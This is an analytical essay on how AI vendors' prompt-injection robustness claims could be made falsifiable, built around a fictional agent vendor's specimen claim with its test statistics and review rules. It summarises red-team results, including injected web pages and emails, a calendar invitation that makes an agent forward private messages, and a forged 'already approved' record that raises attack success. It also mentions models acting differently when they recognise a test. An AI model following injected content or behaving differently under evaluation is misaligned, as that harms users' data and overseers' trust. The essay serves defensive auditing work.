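The Code has little enforcement record to judge it by. ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not demand information, access to models or recalls until August 2, 2026. It can now fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

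### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, prohibits developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and may not misstate whether they follow it.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers only harm that involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. A false claim that safeguards reliably block such help could break the law, but a false claim about injected emails usually wouldn't. The imagined bank's $5 million loss to a hijacked agent, for example, is only 1/200 of the damage threshold.

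SB 53 also exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This seems fair to a company that honestly reports finding no universal jailbreak and turns out to be wrong a week later. The exemption would give much less protection to a company that had already received a report of one, so it is worth asking what the developer knew when it made the claim.

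Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which apply to the large developers and are capped at $1 million per violation. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue, which is probably less than the bad publicity would cost it.

### Better security or more paperwork

OMB correctly complained that the attestation form was unproven, but its memorandum gave no evidence that the form had failed. Agencies only began collecting signatures in 2024, which left less than two years to notice an effect. Even if successful attacks had fallen, it would have been hard to credit the form, since vendors were changing many other things.

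The best evidence against self-attestation is probably MORSECORP's score, which was 246 points too high on a 313-point scale. The Defense Department relied on contractors to score themselves for years, but in November 2025 it began phasing in a program that requires outside assessors for many of them, evidently because it didn't trust their self-assessments.

Some evidence suggests that checking basic controls helps. The British government reports that organisations with the controls behind its Cyber Essentials certificate make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. Careful organisations are more likely to adopt the controls, so the certificate doesn't explain the whole difference, but even a much smaller reduction would justify some paperwork. The controls include measures known to stop common attacks, such as installing software updates promptly, whereas no comparable list exists for prompt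 injection.

Dropping a standard form doesn't necessarily reduce paperwork. Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) predicts that the new ad hoc approach will create more uncertainty for vendors. If twenty agencies each wrote their own questionnaire, a vendor selling to all of them would have to complete twenty instead of one standard form, and buyers would find the answers harder to compare.

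A signature also means that somebody with authority in the company has to ask whether the statement is true, and that an employee who knows it is false has a document to point to. Skadden's *DOJ Settlement With Medical Technology Company Signals Expanding Cybersecurity FCA Risk* (2025) advises companies to make sure their statements about security compliance are accurate. A company can follow that advice by improving its security or, more cheaply, by promising less.

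For AI robustness, an attestation would be most useful for facts that outsiders can't discover by attacking the model. Suppose a vendor runs five injection tests and its system card includes only the one in which its model did best. The published result is true, and an outsider who repeats the test will confirm it, but only people inside the company know about the other four. If an executive had to sign a statement that the card included every injection test of that version, leaving four out would make the statement false, and anyone who ran them could prove it.

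## A specimen robustness claim, clause by clause

None of the claims so far gives a buyer everything needed to check it. The table shows what each one contains. "Part" means the claim is vague on that point or leaves the reader to infer it. The refutation column shows whether the claimant said in advance what result would prove the claim false.

| Claim | Version and settings | Attacks | Budget | Success criterion | Uncertainty | Expiry | Outside access | Refutation | Remedy |
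|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 in the browser, 0 of 129 | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| GPT-5.5 connectors, 0.963 | Part | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Claude Code auto mode, 0 of 720 | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | No | No | Part | No | No |
| Fable 5, no universal jailbreak | Part | Part | Yes | Part | No | No | Part | No | No |
| Fable 5 classifier, "over 99%" | Part | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
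| OpenAI contract, services match documentation | No | No | No | No | No | Part | No | Part | Yes |
| Infineon chip, AVA_VAN.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part |
| IntelliVision, "cannot be fooled" | No | Yes | No | Part | No | No | Part | Part | No |

Some of these marks are debatable, but the pattern would hold if a few changed. The first five claims are all about the security of AI products. They describe the attacks at least partly, but none has an expiry date, a refutation condition or a remedy. OpenAI's contract has a remedy but no promise about attacks that could trigger it. The Infineon certificate is the most complete, though BSI gives no warranty on the chip.

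### The specimen

The claim is for an agent that browses the web and reads its user's email. The vendor (Larkfield), the testing laboratory (Harrow Lab) and all their results are fictional.

1. Product. This claim covers Larkfield Browse 4.2, build 4.2.6, in its default settings, with page filter 9 and action checker 5 switched on. It does not cover the model on its own, or accounts in which either safeguard is off.
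2. Attacks. The claim covers harm that a stranger causes through the content of a web page or an email, whether or not that content gives the agent an instruction. It excludes calendars, shared files and other connected services, malicious browser extensions, stolen passwords, and users who misuse their own agent.
3. Attacker. The attacker is a professional tester who knows how both safeguards work but has no source code or model weights. In each scenario the tester has 20 attempts, including practice, and may revise the attack after each one. The tester may spend one hour and $20 of computing.
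4. Success. An attack succeeds if the agent sends private data to an outsider, moves money, deletes something or changes a security setting when the user did not ask for it.
5. Limits. In new scenarios written by the same method, the attacker succeeds within 20 attempts in under 1% of web-page scenarios and under 3% of email scenarios. If someone reports a covered attack that works in at least 10 of 20 fresh runs, Larkfield will stop it within 30 days.
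6. Evidence. Harrow Lab wrote a pool of scenarios, drew the test scenarios from it at random and obtained the results in the schedule. Larkfield saw none of the scenarios before the test.
7. Duration. The claim runs from March 1 to September 1, 2027. Harrow Lab repeats the test with new scenarios every three months, and before Larkfield releases any change to the model, the safeguards or the agent's tools. If more than five scenarios break on either surface, Larkfield withdraws the claim until a new test supports it.
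8. Disclosure. Larkfield publishes the counts, the scoring rules and a list, signed by a director, of every injection test it ran on this build. Vetted testers may see the scenarios and transcripts. Anyone may report an attack without a non-disclosure agreement and publish it after 90 days. Larkfield lists every report it receives, with its date, surface and severity, including reports that fall outside the claim.
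9. Refutation. The claim is false if a qualified tester repeats the test with new scenarios and breaks at least 17 of 1,049 web-page scenarios or at least 17 of 348 email scenarios. It is also false if Larkfield misses the 30-day deadline in clause 5. A panel of three people without recent ties to Larkfield rules within 30 days.
10. Remedy. Within five days of a ruling that the claim is false, Larkfield corrects it wherever it appears, credits every customer with 10% of the quarter's fees and lets customers leave without penalty.

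| Schedule of results | Web pages | Email |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 1,049 | 348 |
| Broken at the first attempt (ASR at 1) | 1 (0.10%) | 1 (0.29%) |
| Broken within 20 attempts (ASR at 20) | 3 (0.29%) | 4 (1.15%) |
| 95% upper bound on ASR at 20 | 0.74% | 2.6% |
| Testing cost per broken scenario | $59,000 | $15,000 |
| Known successes that the scorer missed | 6 of 300 | 9 of 300 |
| Ordinary tasks that the safeguards blocked | 11 of 1,000 | 14 of 1,000 |

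### Product, attacks and attacker

Clause 1 names the safeguards because they can matter more than the model. In the Opus 4.8 figures that VentureBeat reproduced, browser attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them.

The interface can matter as well. In *JevBreak*, Birur, Kumar and colleagues (2026) attacked seven decision models, which choose from a fixed list of answers, such as the departments that could handle a complaint. They attacked one model, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, through two interfaces. The attack produced the researchers' chosen wrong answer in 88.2% of cases through one interface and 76.5% through the other. The interfaces differ in several ways, so the researchers can't say what caused the gap. Even so, a buyer who knew only the model's name couldn't tell which figure applied.

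Clause 2 includes the words "whether or not that content gives the agent an instruction" because people disagree about whether Rehberger's attack on Claude Code was a prompt injection. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, puts that attack's success rate at roughly 60% to 80% on a small sample. A buyer whose data has leaked doesn't care whether the attack counts as a prompt injection, so Larkfield defines the attack by its route and its result.

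*JevBreak* gives another reason for a broad definition. A plain command to choose the wrong answer worked on gpt-6-luna 1.2% of the time. When the researchers added a false record that someone had already approved that answer, the rate rose to 68.2%. A vendor that tested only plain commands could have reported that the model was nearly immune.

Clause 3 lists the attacker's skill, access and budget separately because Common Criteria's point system for attack potential doesn't suit AI models. It also matters who the attacker is. TechRepublic reports that in OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, so Luna looked the most robust. Gray Swan's benchmark ranked the three models in the opposite order.

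Harrow Lab should also make its test sessions look like ordinary use, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) addresses this problem.

### How many scenarios the limits require

Larkfield doesn't claim that no attack will ever succeed. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, as The Decoder noted, and a claim of zero would need an infinite test. A claim of "under 1%" needs a finite one. Solving the equation behind the 0.42% bound for *n* instead of *p* gives the number of independent scenarios a tester needs to support "under *p*" at 95% confidence with no breaks:

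*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

For 1% this gives 298.1, so the tester needs 299 scenarios. For 0.1% it gives 2,994.2, so the tester needs 2,995. The rule of three gives nearly the same answers. Anthropic's browser test of Opus 5 had 129 environments, fewer than half the 299 needed to claim "under 1%" even with no breaks.

A test that permits some breaks has to be larger. If the tester permits *c* breaks, the chance of seeing *c* or fewer at the claimed limit must still be at most 5%:

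Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*) ≤ 0.05, summed from *i* = 0 to *c*

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* scenarios out of *n*. The last column of the table shows how often a good product would pass, where "good" means that its true rate is one-fifth of the limit.

| Breaks permitted | Scenarios for "under 1%" | Scenarios for "under 0.1%" | Chance that a good product passes |
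|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 | 76% |
| 3 | 773 | 7,752 | 93% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 10,511 | 98% |

A vendor that chose the cheapest test would therefore fail it almost half the time, even if its product's true break rate were one-fifth of the rate it claimed. Larkfield paid for 1,049 web-page scenarios so that it could pass with up to five breaks. For email, it set the limit at 3%, so it needed only 348 scenarios to allow the same five breaks.

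The vendor has to choose the number of permitted breaks before the test. Suppose it plans 299 scenarios, sees one break, and then extends the test to 473, hoping to see no more. If the product's true break rate is exactly 1%, this raises its chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%. More extensions would raise it further.

The scenarios also have to be independent, which is harder to arrange than a large number of attempts. Anthropic reports about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts for each result in a chart of browser attacks from the Claude Opus 4.5 release, with an attacker that gets 100 attempts per environment. If every attempt reached the model, each result comes from 22 to 32 environments. Even a perfect score in 32 independent environments would support only a claim of "under 9%".

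Five breaks or fewer out of 1,049 support the claim of "under 1%", and 17 or more refute it, because a product exactly at the limit would break 17 or more times in less than 4% of tests. Anything from six to 16 is inconclusive, and under clause 7 Larkfield then withdraws the claim without anyone calling it false. The threshold of 17 protects an honest vendor, since a product with a true rate of 0.5% would reach it less than once in 10,000 tests. A product with a true rate of 2% would reach it about 84% of the time.

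### Counts, intervals and the cost of a success

*JevBreak* is a useful example for the schedule of results. Birur and colleagues took 240 records, such as complaints and contract clauses, and tried to force every wrong answer to each one, which made 990 attacks per model. They counted an attack only if the model had answered correctly before it, so the number of eligible attacks, which their tables report, ranges from 715 to 984 across models. Without that number, a reader couldn't tell that the least robust model, GLiNER2.5, had got 35% of the records wrong before any attack.

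They also give 95% Wilson confidence intervals, which have a nonzero width even when the observed rate is zero. Of 984 attacks on the most robust model, JEV 1.14, 31.6% succeeded, with an interval of about 29% to 35%. That interval is probably too narrow, because several of those attacks target the same record and may succeed or fail together. The researchers count each record once when measuring how often the attacker could force every wrong answer. This was possible on 48 of 238 records, or 20.2%, with an interval of about 16% to 26%.

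The paper's most unusual figure is the cost of a successful attack, which ranged from $0.0020 to $0.0201. The campaign against the seven models cost $32.27 in model use and produced roughly 4,100 successes, an average of less than a cent each. A success against gpt-6-luna cost about seven times as much through the second interface as through the first ($0.0478 against $0.0067), although the attack success rates were much closer (76.5% and 88.2%).

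The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security, so they have an interest in alarming results. Their costs also leave out the labour of designing the attack, which would be most of the expense. Larkfield's costs include labour and come to at most $170 per scenario if a tester costs $150 an hour. Its 1,049 web-page scenarios would then cost up to about $178,000, or $59,000 for each of the three breaks they produced.

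Harrow Lab spent about $15,000 per break on email attacks, but a criminal might be able to reuse an attack, and one that worked on 1,000 users would cost only $15 per victim. The $15,000 is best read as the cost of finding a new attack. It also helps a buyer compare versions, since a higher cost per break at the same budget means that testers had to work harder.

### Missed successes and blocked work

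A program scores Larkfield's test, and people review every success it flags. This review removes false alarms but doesn't catch successes the program missed. Even if reviewers also checked a sample of 500 apparent failures and found no mistakes, the program could still be missing successes in 0.6% of attempts. With about 21,000 attempts in the web-page test, that would be as many as 126 missed successes.

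Harrow Lab instead tests the program on 300 attacks that the lab knows succeeded, and the program misses six. The true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 3.9%. Allowing for that raises the upper bound for web pages from 0.74% to about 0.77%, which is still under the limit.

The last row of the schedule shows how often the protection blocks users' tasks. At 11 blocked tasks in 1,000, someone who gives the agent 20 web tasks a day would lose about one every five days.

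### Retesting, disclosure and rulings

Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, point out that evidence can go out of date after deployment, when the model, the data or the conditions of use change. *JevBreak* shows that this can happen even when a model improves. The newer version of JEV resisted 107 attacks that had worked on the old one but fell to 57 that the old one had resisted. The overall attack success rate went down, but a buyer who relied on one of the tasks where the new failures clustered could have been worse off. Clause 7 therefore requires a new test before each change, even if Larkfield expects the change to help.

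Under Clause 8, the public gets enough evidence to judge whether the claim held up, while only vetted testers get material that would help an attacker. Buyers can use the severity scores on the public list to decide which reports to worry about, but the scores don't affect whether the claim counts as false. If they did, Larkfield could grade a break as minor and say the claim still held.

Larkfield also has no vote on the ruling, and the panel can ask for Larkfield's usage records. When Anthropic rejected a reported jailbreak of Fable 5 in June 2026, it relied partly on a review of recent usage that had found no real circumvention of its safeguards, according to SecurityWeek. Anthropic may well have been right, but nobody else could look at the records it had reviewed.

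The rules for choosing the panel could follow *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), which would restrict confidential reviewers to unaffiliated academics and staff of national AI safety institutes, with fixed three-year terms. Reviewers would have to step aside if they had worked with the developer in the previous five years. The paper acknowledges that few people are qualified and that some have ties to the laboratories. A strict recusal rule could therefore leave Larkfield's panel short of experts on browser attacks, and the panel might have to include someone who knows less about them.

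Under this remedy, a bank that pays Larkfield $200,000 a year would get a $5,000 credit. That is far too little to cover a leak, but it is more specific than the remedies vendors now offer for a failed defence. The right to leave without penalty may be worth more to the bank than the credit.

### A report that refutes the claim and one that doesn't

In April 2027, a university group that the panel accepts as qualified repeats the web-page test. It writes 1,049 new scenarios using Harrow Lab's method, stays within the budget and breaks 22 of them, or 2.1%.

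Larkfield objects to four of the breaks. In three scenarios the testers had made more than 20 attempts, and in the fourth they had used an account with the action checker switched off. The panel agrees and removes those four scenarios, which leaves 18 breaks in 1,045 scenarios. If the true break rate were 1%, 18 or more breaks would occur only about 2% of the time. The panel rules that the claim is false, and Larkfield corrects it and pays the credits.

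Nobody has shown that a customer was hacked, and Larkfield may still have the safest browsing agent on the market. It could immediately issue a new claim of "under 3%", which would be less attractive to customers but better supported, given 18 breaks in 1,045.

In May, a researcher shows that a calendar invitation can make the agent forward a user's private messages. The attack works in 14 of 20 runs. This is more alarming than anything in the April report, but it doesn't refute the claim, because clause 2 excludes calendars. Larkfield may say so, but it can't say the product resisted the attack. It must also add the researcher's report to its public list, where customers who connect a calendar will learn that no claim covers that connection.

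The boundary depends on how the attack reaches the agent. If the same invitation had arrived in an email, clause 2 would have covered it. A rate of 14 in 20 would have started the 30-day period, and the claim would have become false if the attack still worked in at least 10 of 20 runs when the period ended. Without this second condition, Larkfield could leave a known, reliable attack unfixed for months, because a single attack hardly changes an average over 1,049 scenarios.

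### Objections

A vendor could narrow its claim until it was true but useless. Larkfield could exclude email next year, then any page that requires a login, until the claim covered little more than tasks like reading the weather forecast. *The Evaluation Differential* describes a similar danger in its own scheme for restricting safety claims to what the tests support. If the developer alone defines the conditions of use, the audit may become "compliance theatre" that approves whatever the developer wanted to say.

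Written exclusions at least let a buyer see how the claim has been narrowed, and a long run of calendar attacks on Larkfield's public list would make the calendar exclusion embarrassing. Many buyers won't read the exclusions or the list, so a better protection is for large buyers to agree on a minimum scope, like the one protection profiles set for smart cards. A vendor then couldn't sell an email agent on a claim that excludes email.

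Vendors will train on any test that becomes public, which does no harm unless someone uses the same attacks to measure the model afterwards. Harrow Lab therefore writes 1,397 new scenarios each quarter across the two surfaces, and can publish the old ones once it retires them. Larkfield might still learn the laboratory's style after several rounds. Switching laboratories every year or two would reduce that risk but make results harder to compare over time.

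Cost is a problem for small vendors. At $170 a scenario, one full round of Larkfield's test costs about $237,000, and four rounds a year cost nearly $1 million. A small vendor could make a weaker claim, such as "under 5%", which needs only 59 scenarios if none produces a break. That would cost about $10,000 and give a buyer much more information than an adjective would. Automated attacks cost even less. *JevBreak* used about $142 of model time, including the extra experiments.

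Small vendors could also share a test. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes one that several leading laboratories shared, Gray Swan's injection competition. Its $40,000 prize pool is about $3,100 for each of the 13 models, before the organisers' own costs. A shared competition can't cover all the safeguards and settings of each product, so a small vendor would have to add a short test of its own.

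The hardest objection to answer is that falsifiable claims punish candour. VentureBeat's article on prompt injection compared four vendors' disclosures and found that Anthropic had published the most. Its headline was that Anthropic's browser agent "got hijacked 31.5% of the time". Vendors that published less gave journalists nothing comparable to quote. A claim like Larkfield's adds a formal ruling and a payment to the bad publicity, so a cautious executive may well prefer to publish nothing.

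The specimen reduces the penalty because an inconclusive test leads to withdrawal rather than a ruling, the credit has a fixed size, and a claim about a good product has almost no chance of being refuted by bad luck. None of this helps if rivals can stay silent without consequence. Buyers would have to treat a missing figure as worse than a mediocre one, and large buyers could refuse to consider a vendor that gives none. Until they do, the vendor that makes the most honest claim may lose sales to the vaguest competitor.

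### Other proposals for auditing claims

Several researchers have proposed ways to audit safety claims, but most don't say what should happen when a claim fails. In *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, Samadi (2026) scores public documents from 0 to 4 in eight weighted categories, such as scope, threat model, evidence, and safeguards and residual risk, and reports confidence in the evidence separately. The separation is useful because a clear document may rest on tests that nobody outside the company can inspect. The Opus 5 browser result, for example, would probably get a high score for documentation but only medium confidence.

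However, a weighted total can hide a missing clause. A document with full marks in seven categories and nothing for monitoring and revision would still score 88 out of 100, although its readers would not know when the claim stopped being true. A buyer should check that every clause is present before adding up the scores.

Owotogbe and colleagues set out what an auditing method should contain instead of grading particular documents. They derived 43 requirements from 74 studies and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. About 81% of the ratings were favourable, which is encouraging but not very strong evidence, since people rarely object to requirements that sound sensible. Nobody has yet tested whether the requirements improve real audits. The practitioners' comments led to a 44th requirement, on external components and suppliers, which applies directly to Larkfield because its calendar problem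 came from a connected service.

Their definition of a robustness claim is close to the first five clauses of the specimen. It requires an identified system, stated acceptable behaviour, specified conditions and acceptance criteria, but not an expiry date, a judge or a remedy.

Other proposals deal with the institutions around a claim. *The Evaluation Differential* suggests a public registry, so that a developer can't submit only its convenient claims for audit. The NeurIPS proposal would require confidence intervals for all numerical safety claims in research papers and set different levels of disclosure for sensitive evidence. Its pilot would send at most five papers per cycle to confidential review, which reflects the shortage of qualified reviewers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for outside assessment of leading companies' safety and security practices, which would catch problems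 that no single product claim covers.

*Position* (2026) is more pessimistic and argues that behavioural tests can't verify the safety claims that governance now demands. Larkfield avoids part of this difficulty by claiming much less than safety. Its claim concerns how often a specified attacker causes specified kinds of harm, which tests can measure.

Audits can also go wrong. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined their own audits of five safety benchmarks on two models and found five ways hidden details of the procedure could produce the conclusion. When they applied a six-point check to their results, none qualified as confirmatory. The study is small, and it concerns whether benchmarks measure what they should rather than whether agents resist attack. Still, Harrow Lab could make the same kind of mistake, for instance by running the test with a browser setting that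 stops some planted text from loading. Larkfield's panel should therefore be able to inspect the laboratory's code and settings as well as its results.
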